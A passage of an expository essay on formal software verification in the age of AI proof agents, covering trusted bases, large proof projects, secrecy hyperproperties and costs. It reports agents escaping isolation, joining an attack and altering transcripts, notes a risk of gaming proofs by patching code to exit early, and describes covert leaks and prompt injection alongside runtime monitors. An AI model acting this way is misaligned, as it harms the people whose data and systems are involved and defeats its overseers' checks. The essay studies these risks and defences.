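Everything before `:=` is the statement that for any whole numbers *b* and *x*, if neither is negative, then their sum isn't negative. The last line is the proof, which names a library theorem about adding two such numbers and supplies the conditions `hb` and `hx`. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, puts *b* and *x* into the library theorem and compares the result with the statement. The two match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the agent had named a theorem about multiplication, they wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof.

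A long proof consists of many steps like this one. An agent may find them through insight, copying or thousands of failed attempts, and the kernel checks them all in the same way. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. If a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the result and the agent has to try again, which only wastes time.

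Some verifiers don't have such a small checker. Dafny and Verus turn code into logical formulas and pass them to Z3, an automatic solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Both tools normally accept Z3's result without a proof that a smaller program could check.

### What the checker takes as given

The deposit theorem is true, but the bank's program could still produce a negative balance if it stores balances as signed 64-bit integers. An `Int` in Lean has no size limit, but the largest signed 64-bit integer is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, and adding 1 to it usually gives the most negative one. The kernel can't detect that `Int` describes the bank's numbers poorly.

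| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong at the bank |
|---|---|
| Specification and axioms | The contract limits withdrawals for each account, and the bank wanted a limit for each customer |
| Translation into the proof language | The translated program leaves out what happens when a payment fails |
| Model of the language or machine | The model has no largest number |
| Compiler | The machine code skips a check that is in the source code |
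| Libraries | A library function rounds amounts in a way the proof doesn't expect |
| Operating system and hardware | The system reports that a record is on disk before it is |
| Checker | A bug lets an agent prove a false statement |

The Ethereum Foundation published a similar list in May 2026 after a bug in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. Engineers had verified parts of it in Lean, relying on one tool to bring in the system's rules from Rust and another to bring in the official description of the RISC-V processor. Anyone who runs a Lean program also relies on Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages the program's memory.

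Translation is especially risky when an agent does it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives examples from a benchmark in which models had to describe existing systems in TLA+. Claude's description of etcd's replication code was essentially the one from the original research paper and had little to do with etcd. Another description kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Across the leading models, descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

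Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They recommend a mechanical translator based on a formal definition of the programming language. Engineers can prove such a translator correct, and when they find a mistake in one of its rules, they can fix every translation that used that rule. Comparing the two programs on generated inputs, as AWS engineers did with Cedar, takes less work but is a weaker check.

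Checkers can have bugs as well, and a checker that accepts files from an untrusted author also has to withstand hostile ones. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for small programs that people load into the Linux kernel, each with a certificate showing that it is safe. Its developers compared Keel with an existing checker on about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The test found five of the bugs that the developers list in the existing checker, including two that they found in no other way. Some certificates also set off internal warnings, which halt a machine configured to stop on warnings.

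### Crash freedom in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published a project in which people had almost no proof to read and no new specification to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

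Many open-source projects already have a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random data to a library so that developers can see whether it crashes. The project, called OSS-Verify, turns each harness into a specification:

1. It compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors, adding checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or an undefined operation.
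2. It combines that program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. OSS-Verify then generates a new statement for the patched program.

The finished theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each of them, the program must end normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. If the harness also checks that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, as some do, the proof covers that too.

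Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to 239 harnesses. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that a program with a proof of that length has 18,000 machine instructions, which works out to about 33 lines of proof per instruction. It puts the total for all the proofs at about 180 million lines. A total of a billion lines has also been reported, but 239 proofs of typical length would come to about 143 million, so the lower figure is more plausible.

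People need to review hardly any of the agent's proof. According to Lim and colleagues, they still have to trust the harness, the exact statement being proved, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq checker, along with the computer and compiler the checker depends on.

Claude could also change the program, which made gaming possible, since a program that exits immediately never crashes. OSS-Verify penalised patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. It also logged every patch for an audit.

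The project found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate. OpenNET reports that one of the bugs was a security vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, where certain inputs overflow a buffer.

Still, a proof about a harness covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data from a stream. Its harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it:

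| | Harness | Ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | Any length from 4 bytes | 64 bytes |
| First read | Up to 64 bytes, from the start | 40 bytes, from the start |
| Second read | None | 40 bytes, although only 24 remain |
| Result | Always safe | Reads 16 bytes past the end |

The library compares each request with the length of the whole stream instead of the length that remains. The first read always starts at the beginning, where the two lengths are equal, so the harness can't crash and the proof is correct. But any program that reads the stream in two parts may receive 16 bytes of unrelated memory, which could contain a password.

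Lim and colleagues then measured how much of each real library the harnesses use, examining 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had released. On average, a harness called 22.1% of the functions its library offers to other programs. The harness for the web cache Varnish called 0.7%.

Lim and colleagues instead propose a harness that turns its input into any legal sequence of calls, such as opening a stream, reading from it five times and opening another. An agent works out which sequences are legal from the code and documentation, and people review the result. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average. Nobody has proved them crash-free yet, and Lim and colleagues published them as a challenge. The proofs will be harder because the agent has to find an invariant that holds after any number of calls, such as that the reading position never passes the end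 of the stream.

### A compiled test program for Signal

Crash freedom is useful because it means the same thing for every program, but proving it doesn't show that a messaging app keeps messages secret. Google DeepMind's project on Signal, announced in November 2026, needed a specification specific to that software. Experts decided what to prove, and agents based on a Gemini model wrote the proofs in Lean over four weeks. Signal employees gave feedback on the method.

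EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs concern a compiled test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They cover selected security guarantees in that program and don't cover all of libsignal, the library behind the Signal app.

Published figures for the size of the proof differ. The web summary, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the technical paper and EconoTimes give about 6.5 million. The paper's figure is the better one for the total, though the summary's is still true as a minimum and may count only part of the material.

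According to Schock's German news article *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (2026), people had to review only about 1% of the code base. The specifications and machine descriptions behind the proofs still run to 26,000 lines, far longer than the specifications that people often misjudged in experiments. Experts decided what to prove, but nobody has measured how many mistakes such experts miss in a specification of this size.

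DeepMind tested whether the specification could detect known mistakes. Schock reports that its researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the code secure, which could also mean that the agent wasn't good enough. The results also show that the security properties weren't so weak that any program would satisfy them, although two bugs are a small sample.

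| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 239 test programs for 123 libraries | One test program for Signal |
| Property | Never crashes on inputs under 64 MB | Selected security guarantees for one-to-one messaging |
| Where the specification came from | Existing fuzz harnesses | Experts |
| Size of the proofs | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean |
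| Bugs | Hundreds found | Two old bugs put back, both detected |

According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), DeepMind has published its project files, so others can inspect the statements and run the checker themselves.

### What proving compiled code removes

Both projects proved properties of machine code. A proof about source code needs a model of the programming language and has to assume that the compiler is correct. It often has to include assumptions about libraries too. AWS engineers, for example, wrote 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's libraries. If engineers compile the program and its libraries into a single file and prove a property of that file, they can drop those assumptions. A compiler bug that affected the property would make the proof fail.

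Machine instructions also tend to be simpler to describe than a programming language, and one description works for programs in C, Rust or any other language that compiles to the same instructions. Leip (2026) gives these reasons for working at this level in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip's team published a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most servers. x86 instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V.

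Only people who run the exact file the proof covers can leave the compiler out of the trusted base. Most users of the libraries in OSS-Verify run versions compiled for x86 or ARM instead, normally without the added checks that turn a memory error into a crash. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, but these users have to trust their own compilers, and any new compilation produces a file that the old proof doesn't cover.

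Proofs about machine code can also make specifications harder to read. A simple property like "this program never crashes" is as short to state for machine code as for source code. But the bank's contract refers to a balance, and at machine level somebody has to specify which bytes in memory hold it. A manager can't judge whether those details are right, so the bank would need a second proof connecting the readable contract to the detailed one.

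### Bugs found in verified systems

Researchers had tested verified systems for bugs long before agents wrote proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three research systems that coordinate several computers. They reviewed the code, ran tests and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

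Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code connecting the verified program to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. One bug in Verdi's connecting code could lose data if a server crashed while updating its saved state. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, which is where unverified distributed systems often have serious ones. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the interface between verified and unverified code, so the researchers built a tool to test that interface, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

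For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers have proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The tests found errors in its front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. They also exposed a gap in its machine model, which didn't require a number to fit into the 16 bits an instruction has for it, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions.

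The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in its verified middle section, although every other compiler they tested had bugs of that kind. This is better evidence than the railway record because outsiders ran the same tests on verified and unverified software.

The proofs about lean-zip, the compression program that agents made faster, had a similar gap. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the program revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The theorem that decompression returns the original data was still true, but it covered only the program's mathematical definition. The compiled program also used the runtime to manage its memory, so a proof about the compiled file would have had to cover the runtime as well.

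### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs about programs could never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written a proof. They explain the proof to colleagues, look for simpler versions and use the theorem in other work, which exposes mistakes. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because it would be long, dull and of no use for anything else. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

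They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system is provably correct tend to remove its other safeguards, making any failure much worse. A bank would take this risk if it stopped testing its withdrawal code once the code had been proved correct.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) rejected the social argument because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether people have discussed it. He objected instead that mathematics can establish what a program does only on an abstract machine, which behaves as described by definition. Whether a physical computer behaves that way is a question of fact, like whether a bridge will hold a given weight, and people can answer it only by observing the computer. The railway engineers accepted this in practice when they added check codes to detect memory faults.

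Agents have made the first objection more pressing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that older verified systems such as CompCert went through a social process. Researchers staked their reputations on them, reviewers examined what they had proved, and others built on the results. These systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up.

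Keles also compares proofs with tests. A bug report is easy to check, because anyone can follow the steps and see the program fail. A proof is a claim about every possible case, and one mistake in a definition or a model can undermine all of it. Keles considers the trusted base "still huge" even for compiled code, because it includes formal models of the processor and Linux. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties proved. Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen develops verified cryptography, makes a similar recommendation in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) and has started revising the company's documentation to match.

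In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the main reply to the 1979 objection. He argues that nobody has to read a long proof, because a machine can check every step more reliably than a committee of mathematicians could. People only have to trust a small kernel. Other programmers have written separate kernels for Lean, so a false proof would pass them all only if each had a bug that let it through. Keles reports that whenever a new Lean proof appears, people now discuss whether a model could have exploited a kernel bug, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

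This answers De Millo and colleagues on the proof but not on the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the condition never holds and the Lean version can be proved. Every Lean kernel would accept the proof, and only a person or program that compared the statement with the original would notice the error. In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of its statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

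The best answer to both old objections is probably that many proofs can share parts of the trusted base. Thousands of people use Lean's kernel and the official description of RISC-V, and an error in either would affect all its users. Engineers can test the description of a processor against real chips, which is the kind of observation Fetzer thought necessary, and every project that relies on the description adds to the evidence. The same could become true of a good model of Linux. But only the bank uses the withdrawal contract, so if its reviewers miss the error about customers with two accounts, no other project is likely to find it.

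## Properties that stay outside the specification

The bank can correct a contract that limits withdrawals for each account instead of each customer, because the right rule is as easy to write down as the wrong one. Other things that people care about never get into a contract, because nobody can define them, the tools don't exist yet, or the effort would outweigh the benefit. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) gives a typical question that no verifier settles: whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the library version a company uses.

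| What people want to know | Main barrier |
|---|---|
| Whether any program at all meets its contract | Principle, but agents can get around it by supplying a proof |
| Whether a program's outputs give away secrets | Cost |
| How long a program can take | Present tools and cost |
| Whether its timing gives away secrets | Present processors |
| Whether the world is as the program assumes | Principle |
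| Whether customers find a screen clear and pleasant | Principle, though people can measure parts of it |
| Whether a trained model recognises pedestrians | Principle, as far as anyone knows |
| What an agent did while it was working | None, but it needs a specification of its own |

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave a certain way when they run and others don't, no tool can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `if`.

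The bank's contract can show why. Suppose somebody has built a tool that always decides correctly whether a program meets the withdrawal contract, which also requires the program to finish. Take any other program P and any input *i*, and write this:

```
withdraw(account, amount)
  run P on input i in separate memory, and ignore the result
  balance[account] := balance[account] - amount
```

If P finishes, this is a correct withdrawal function. If P runs forever, the function never reaches its second line and breaks the contract. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes on *i*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case, so the tool can't exist.

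It is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct despite Rice's theorem, as the short proof about withdrawals did. A specification-first workflow only needs a tool that can check the agent's proof, not one that can judge every program. If the agent can't find a proof, it can rewrite the code so that it is easier to prove correct. The bank will sometimes reject a correct program because nobody has proved it correct, but the theorem never forces the bank to accept a wrong one. Astrée, the analyser that Airbus uses, makes a similar trade-off when it gives false alarms.

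### Secrecy depends on more than one run

A single run is enough to show that a program breaks the contracts described so far. If an account falls below zero, nobody needs to look at any other run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a rule of this kind a trace property, a trace being the sequence of states in one run. If *T* is the set of all runs a program can have and *P* is the set of acceptable runs, the program satisfies the rule when

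*T* ⊆ *P*

One of their examples is the rule that a program never writes to the network after it has read a file.

Secrecy is different. Suppose an outsider sees the number 7350 in one of the bank's logs. This is a leak if the number would have been different for a customer with a different balance, and it is harmless if the number was arbitrary. Nobody can tell which from one run. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule that depends on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. It is a collection *H* of acceptable sets of runs, and a program satisfies it when

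*T* ∈ *H*

The best-known example is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer originally defined it for systems that make no free choices: removing every command from users with access to secrets must not change what other users see. For systems that do make free choices, Clarkson and Schneider give a later version, which looks like this in simplified notation:

```
for all runs t1 and t2 in T, there is a run t3 in T with
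    secret_inputs(t3) = secret_inputs(t1)
    public_events(t3) = public_events(t2)
```

Public events are the inputs and outputs that an outsider can see. The formula requires every combination of secrets and public events to be possible, so an outsider who has seen the public events can't rule out any secret.

### A balance inside an identifier

Suppose the bank gives each withdrawal request an identifier and sends the identifiers, and nothing else, to a company that stores its logs. The contract requires only that each identifier be new:

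```
new_identifier()
  ensures  result is not in old(used)
  ensures  used = old(used) ∪ {result}
```

An agent then builds each identifier from the number of the request and the customer's balance, perhaps to make faults easier to trace.

| Customer's balance | Identifiers the contract allows for request 12 | Identifier the agent's program produces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Any unused string | 12-100 |
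| 7,350 | Any unused string | 12-7350 |

Request numbers never repeat, so every identifier is new and the proof succeeds. But the log company can now read customers' balances. The program violates noninterference even though the contract satisfies it, because the contract allows any unused string to appear with any balance. If *t*1 is the run with a balance of 100 and *t*2 is the run with 7,350, then *t*3 would need a balance of 100 and the identifier 12-7350, which the contract allows but the program never produces.

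Yet the program is a correct refinement of the contract, because it does nothing that the contract forbids. Refinement removes runs, which can't break a trace property, since if all the runs in *T* are acceptable, so are all the runs in any subset. But noninterference requires certain runs to exist, and refinement may remove one of them. In an even smaller example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit keeps the bit secret, but one of its refinements always outputs the secret bit.

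*A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes a deliberate form of this leak, in which an insider, or "mole", sends out secrets in an agreed code. An agent could encrypt the balance before putting it into the identifier. The result would look random, and someone reading the logs would have no reason to suspect it.

### Removing the choice

The simplest remedy is to leave the agent no choice of identifier. For example, the contract could require each identifier to be the number of the request. This stops the leak, but the log company can then see how many requests the bank handles. If the bank needs identifiers that are hard to guess, it has to allow random ones and require that the balance not affect how likely each one is. An ordinary postcondition can't express that requirement, because it describes the result of a single run.

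Another remedy is to compare two runs directly. In self-composition, engineers combine two copies of a program into one, give both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, and try to prove that the public outputs are the same. The proof fails for the agent's program because balances of 100 and 7,350 produce different identifiers. Self-composition turns a rule about pairs of runs into an ordinary trace property of the combined program, which existing verifiers can check.

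Clarkson and Schneider show that the same approach works for any rule that a fixed number of runs can break. Some rules have no such number. For example, a system might split a secret into *k* shares and have to avoid ever revealing all of them. It may take *k* runs to reveal them all, so no fixed number of copies is enough for every *k*.

A rule that no two runs may differ in this way also still holds after refinement, since removing runs can't create a forbidden pair. But the bank's original contract fails this stricter rule. It allows two runs with the same public inputs to produce different identifiers, so the bank has to remove that choice first.

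This was a large part of the work on seL4, a small operating system kernel (the part that controls memory and keeps programs apart) with 8,830 lines of C. Engineers had already proved that the C code refines an abstract specification. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues wanted to prove secrecy for that specification and carry the result over to the code, because they estimated that working on the code directly would take about ten times as much effort. The result carries over only if the specification leaves no choice open whose outcome a user can see. They proved secrecy for 98% of the functions in the specification in under 15 person-months, but the rest were too abstract.

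Murray, Matichuk and colleagues report in *seL4* that the whole project took about 51 person-months. About 23 of these went into making the specification less open-ended, and 26 went into the secrecy proofs. The work revealed ways for information to leak that surprised even people who had worked with seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one program might learn whether another still held a reference. The engineers prevented this by restricting how people may set up the system.

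Even with a perfect proof method, strict noninterference would be too strong for most of the bank's software. A cash machine has to show whether it has approved a withdrawal, and that decision depends on the balance. People therefore have to decide which disclosures to allow and write them into the specification.

### Time and side channels

The withdrawal contract has no deadline, so a program that takes a week to pay out can meet it. Engineers usually treat speed as a "non-functional" requirement, along with memory use and other qualities that don't concern the result. Some non-functional requirements do fit into contracts. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) uses one contract to check whether a module keeps to its intended interface. In several small trials, language models wrote code that kept to the interface. For one module,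 however, the tools could verify the full behaviour of the engineers' version but not of the models' versions.

A deadline can be a trace property or a hyperproperty. "Every withdrawal takes less than a second" is a trace property because one slow run breaks it. If the requirement is instead that withdrawals take less than a second on average over all runs, it is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A bank could replace the average with a maximum, which is easier to check, but a system that customers would be happy with might then fail.

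To prove a maximum time, engineers need to know how long the processor may take over each instruction. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report such an analysis for seL4's machine code, so a proof is possible in principle. But Heiser (2022) pointed out in *seL4 Research Update* that the analysis covered an old version of the kernel on old hardware. A test under heavy load would be far cheaper for the bank, although it wouldn't cover every case.

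Timing can also leak secrets. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories that several programs share. Suppose the bank's payment program shares a processor with another company's program. The other program fills a cache with its own data and waits. When the payment program runs, it pushes some of that data out, and which data it pushes out may depend on a customer's details. The other program then reads its data again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the payment program used. Neither program has touched the other's memory, so a proof that their memory is separate still holds. Murray and colleagues excluded such leaks from the seL4 proof.

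A defence called time protection requires the operating system to divide each shared part of the processor between programs or clear it before switching programs. After clearing, the system waits until a fixed time, so that the time the clearing took reveals nothing. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that most of the obstacles are in the hardware. An earlier study found that Intel-type processors and both Arm platforms it tested had no command for clearing many of the parts inside each core, and none had a built-in way to wait until a fixed time. A research processor developed with ETH Zürich now has both.

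Adding time protection to the existing proofs has also been difficult. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, describes a first plan in which the kernel's model recorded every memory address it touched. Many existing proofs relied on nothing changing at certain steps, but the new record changed in more than 125 places. After the team had repaired some of the proofs, over 685 breakages remained. The verification was still unfinished in September 2026.

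Better processors and more work could close these leaks, but no proof covers a leak through something missing from its model. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage slots inside the processor). If the kernel failed to clear them between programs, one program could read what another had left there, and the proof might still hold.

A proof can also omit behaviour that programmers take for granted. Programmers who use seL4 read its manual, but Sison reports that nobody has fully proved that the kernel behaves as the manual describes. The hardest cases are requests that must wait for another program. Sison found no earlier project that had proved preconditions and postconditions for such requests in any operating system, and expects the work on seL4 to show that such proofs are feasible.

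### Cash, customers and taste

A proof can show that the cash machine's program deducts 200 only after the dispenser reports that it has paid out 200, but not that the notes reached the customer or that the person who typed the right PIN owns the account. The bank can only write such facts down as assumptions and check them by other means, such as counting the notes left in each machine and comparing the total with the program's records.

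Whether people like a piece of software is even harder to put into a contract. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define fairly well what an engine must do, but a seat has to satisfy guidelines, buyers' wishes and aesthetic choices, and Keles argues that there is no formula for a good one. Developers can still check some attributes of an interface. For example, the bank can require a minimum text size on the withdrawal screen.

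The bank could also require that nine out of ten customers in a trial understand the message they see when a withdrawal is refused. The requirement is precise, but only people can check it. They would have to repeat the trial whenever an agent rewrote the message, which might happen ten times in an afternoon.

### Components that have learned their task

Suppose a car's software must brake when a pedestrian is in its path. A formal specification of this requirement would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of what the car's camera records. A colour image with a million pixels is a list of three million numbers, three for each pixel. Nobody knows how to write a readable rule that includes the lists showing a child behind a parked car or a person in a wheelchair but excludes those showing a person on a poster. Developers instead collect images, label each by whether it contains a pedestrian,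 and train a model on them. The labels define the correct answer only for those images.

A trained model is a kind of formula, so a very accurate one could in theory serve as the specification for another. But people couldn't judge whether it was right by reading its millions of numbers. They would have to test it on examples, just as they test the model they already have.

Engineers can prove some narrower properties of trained models. One is robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the model's answer. If *f*(*x*) is the answer for image *x* and *ε* is a small number, the property is:

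```
for every image x' in which each colour value differs from x by at most ε:
    f(x') = f(x)
```

The proof can hold even when the model's answer is wrong. If the model misses the pedestrian in *x*, the proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every similar image.

Tests can estimate how often the model is wrong. If it missed one pedestrian in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 randomly chosen images of pedestrians without a miss (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on such a test is therefore fairly good evidence that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000, but only on roads and in weather like those in the images.

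A specification can still cover the software around the model. For example, it could require the car to brake whenever its radar detects an object closer than the stopping distance, whatever the camera model reports. Similarly, the bank could specify, without defining fraud, that a person must review every withdrawal a trained fraud detector flags, or that the detector must never raise a customer's daily limit.

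### What the agent did while it was working

A contract for the withdrawal function covers what the function does, but not what the agent does while writing it. An agent could copy the bank's customer list to an outside server and still deliver the same code and proof as an agent that hadn't, so no check of the code would reveal the copying.

Agents have misbehaved on this scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR also found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

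Companies need other safeguards for an agent's conduct. Permissions limit which files and services an agent can use. Isolation keeps it away from other systems, including other agents. Logs record what it did, but only a log the agent can't edit is reliable evidence. The bank could also give its agent invented customer records to work with, so it has no real ones to copy.

People can write formal specifications for conduct too. *Soteria* (2026) treats each tool that an agent can use as a function with a precondition and a postcondition. It records a run as a list of the agent's calls to those tools, with the inputs and result of each call, and its rules are logical formulas about that list. A rule for the bank's agent might be:

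```
for all steps i < j:
    not (call i reads customer data  and  call j sends data outside the bank)
```

This has the same form as Clarkson and Schneider's rule about files and the network. It is a trace property, so a monitor that observes only the current run can enforce it by blocking the first call that would break it.

Such rules need to cover sequences of calls because each call may look harmless by itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction hidden in an email or web page can lead an agent through a series of ordinary calls that together do harm. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of where the agent's data came from.

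Several recent systems enforce rules about sequences of calls. In *Sapien* (2026), people describe the sequences they allow, and the system permits a call only if the run so far could still become one of them. *MENTOR* (2026) uses temporal logic for the order of calls and separate rules for their inputs. When it blocks a call, it advises the agent what to do first or how to correct the inputs. *VIGIL* (2026) identifies the call that broke a rule. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that checks an agent's whole plan before execution.

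The bank's rule is crude because once the agent had read a single customer record, it couldn't send anything outside, not even a harmless request for a software update. The bank wants outgoing data to be independent of customer data, which is noninterference again. A monitor can't establish this by watching one run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead labels data and tracks the labels as the agent works. It defines a small programming language for agents and gives a machine-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, even if the agent writes and runs new code. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from whether a program finishes.

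Some rules about conduct have the same problem as the rule about pedestrians. If the bank forbids its agent to send "confidential" documents, something has to decide which documents are confidential. Sapien uses a language model to judge conditions like this, and MENTOR uses one to interpret tasks and results in ordinary language. The monitor then applies the bank's rule exactly, but the model may have labelled the documents wrongly.

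## What it costs and what gains have been measured

A bank that wants proof that its withdrawal code meets a contract has to pay for writing and reviewing the contract, writing the code and producing the proof. It has to repeat some of that work whenever its rules change. Agents have made the proofs far cheaper, but there is little good evidence about what people gain from working with specifications.

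### Costs before agents

The best-known costs are from the seL4 operating system kernel. Klein and colleagues published them in 2009, after proving that the kernel's C code follows its specification.

| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification | About 4 person-months |
| Design and code, including a prototype | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse | 9 person-years |

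The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. Some projects needed fewer, such as a proof about Haskell's containers library, which took 8.9 lines per line of code. Writing seL4's specification took about a thirtieth as long as proving that the kernel met it. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a second kernel to take about six person-years, because the tools and experience already existed.

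The European project 4SECURail studied the interface that two radio block centres, the computers that set how far trains may go, use to hand over a train at the border between their areas. It projected that specifying such interfaces formally would bring benefits worth 5.05 times the costs.

This is a forecast rather than a comparison of finished projects. It depends on assumptions about how much trouble a formal specification would prevent and what that trouble would have cost. The benefits could be 80% smaller than projected and still cover the costs. But a standard interface is a favourable case, because many railways and suppliers can share one specification.

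### What agents have changed

Agents have cut the time it takes to write some proofs from months to days or weeks. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove that one step of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The agent produced about 6,000 lines of proof in 94.5 hours, with human guidance but no human-written proof code. Experts had taken several months to prove a closely related step. The agent had an advantage, because it used the experts' proof as a template.

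Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about the Move programming language's borrow checker, a check that stops programs from misusing references to data. The work took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, AI made the work four to five times as fast.

Google DeepMind's project on Signal took five people four weeks, not counting computing. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. The length of a proof is no longer a good guide to how much human work it took. Signal's proofs run to 6.5 million lines, over 30 times as many as seL4's, but took a small fraction of the labour.

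Computing can still be expensive. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's agents used about six billion output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. That would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, Claude Fable 5.1, which is $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's own costs were lower, and few pieces of business software need a proof nearly as hard.

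Failed attempts cost money too. Fiducia's *claude vs student rocq proof* describes Claude's four-day attempt to complete a proof about a programming language. Claude used about $3,000 worth of tokens, compiled the proof more than 3,000 times, and wrote about 1,000 lines of supporting material, but never finished the proof.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. A rough estimate for one component shows how this could happen.

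### An estimate for the withdrawal module

Suppose the bank's withdrawal module has 500 lines of code, and the bank wants a proof that it meets its contract. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- An hour of anyone's time costs $100, and a person-year has 1,600 working hours.
- People spend 60 hours settling and writing the contract and 30 hours reviewing it, with or without agents.
- Without agents, the code takes 40 hours. The proof takes as long per line of code as seL4's did, which comes to about 1,000 hours.
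- With agents, people spend five hours on the code and 20 hours guiding the proof. The proof also uses $3,000 worth of tokens, the amount Fiducia spent on its failed attempt.
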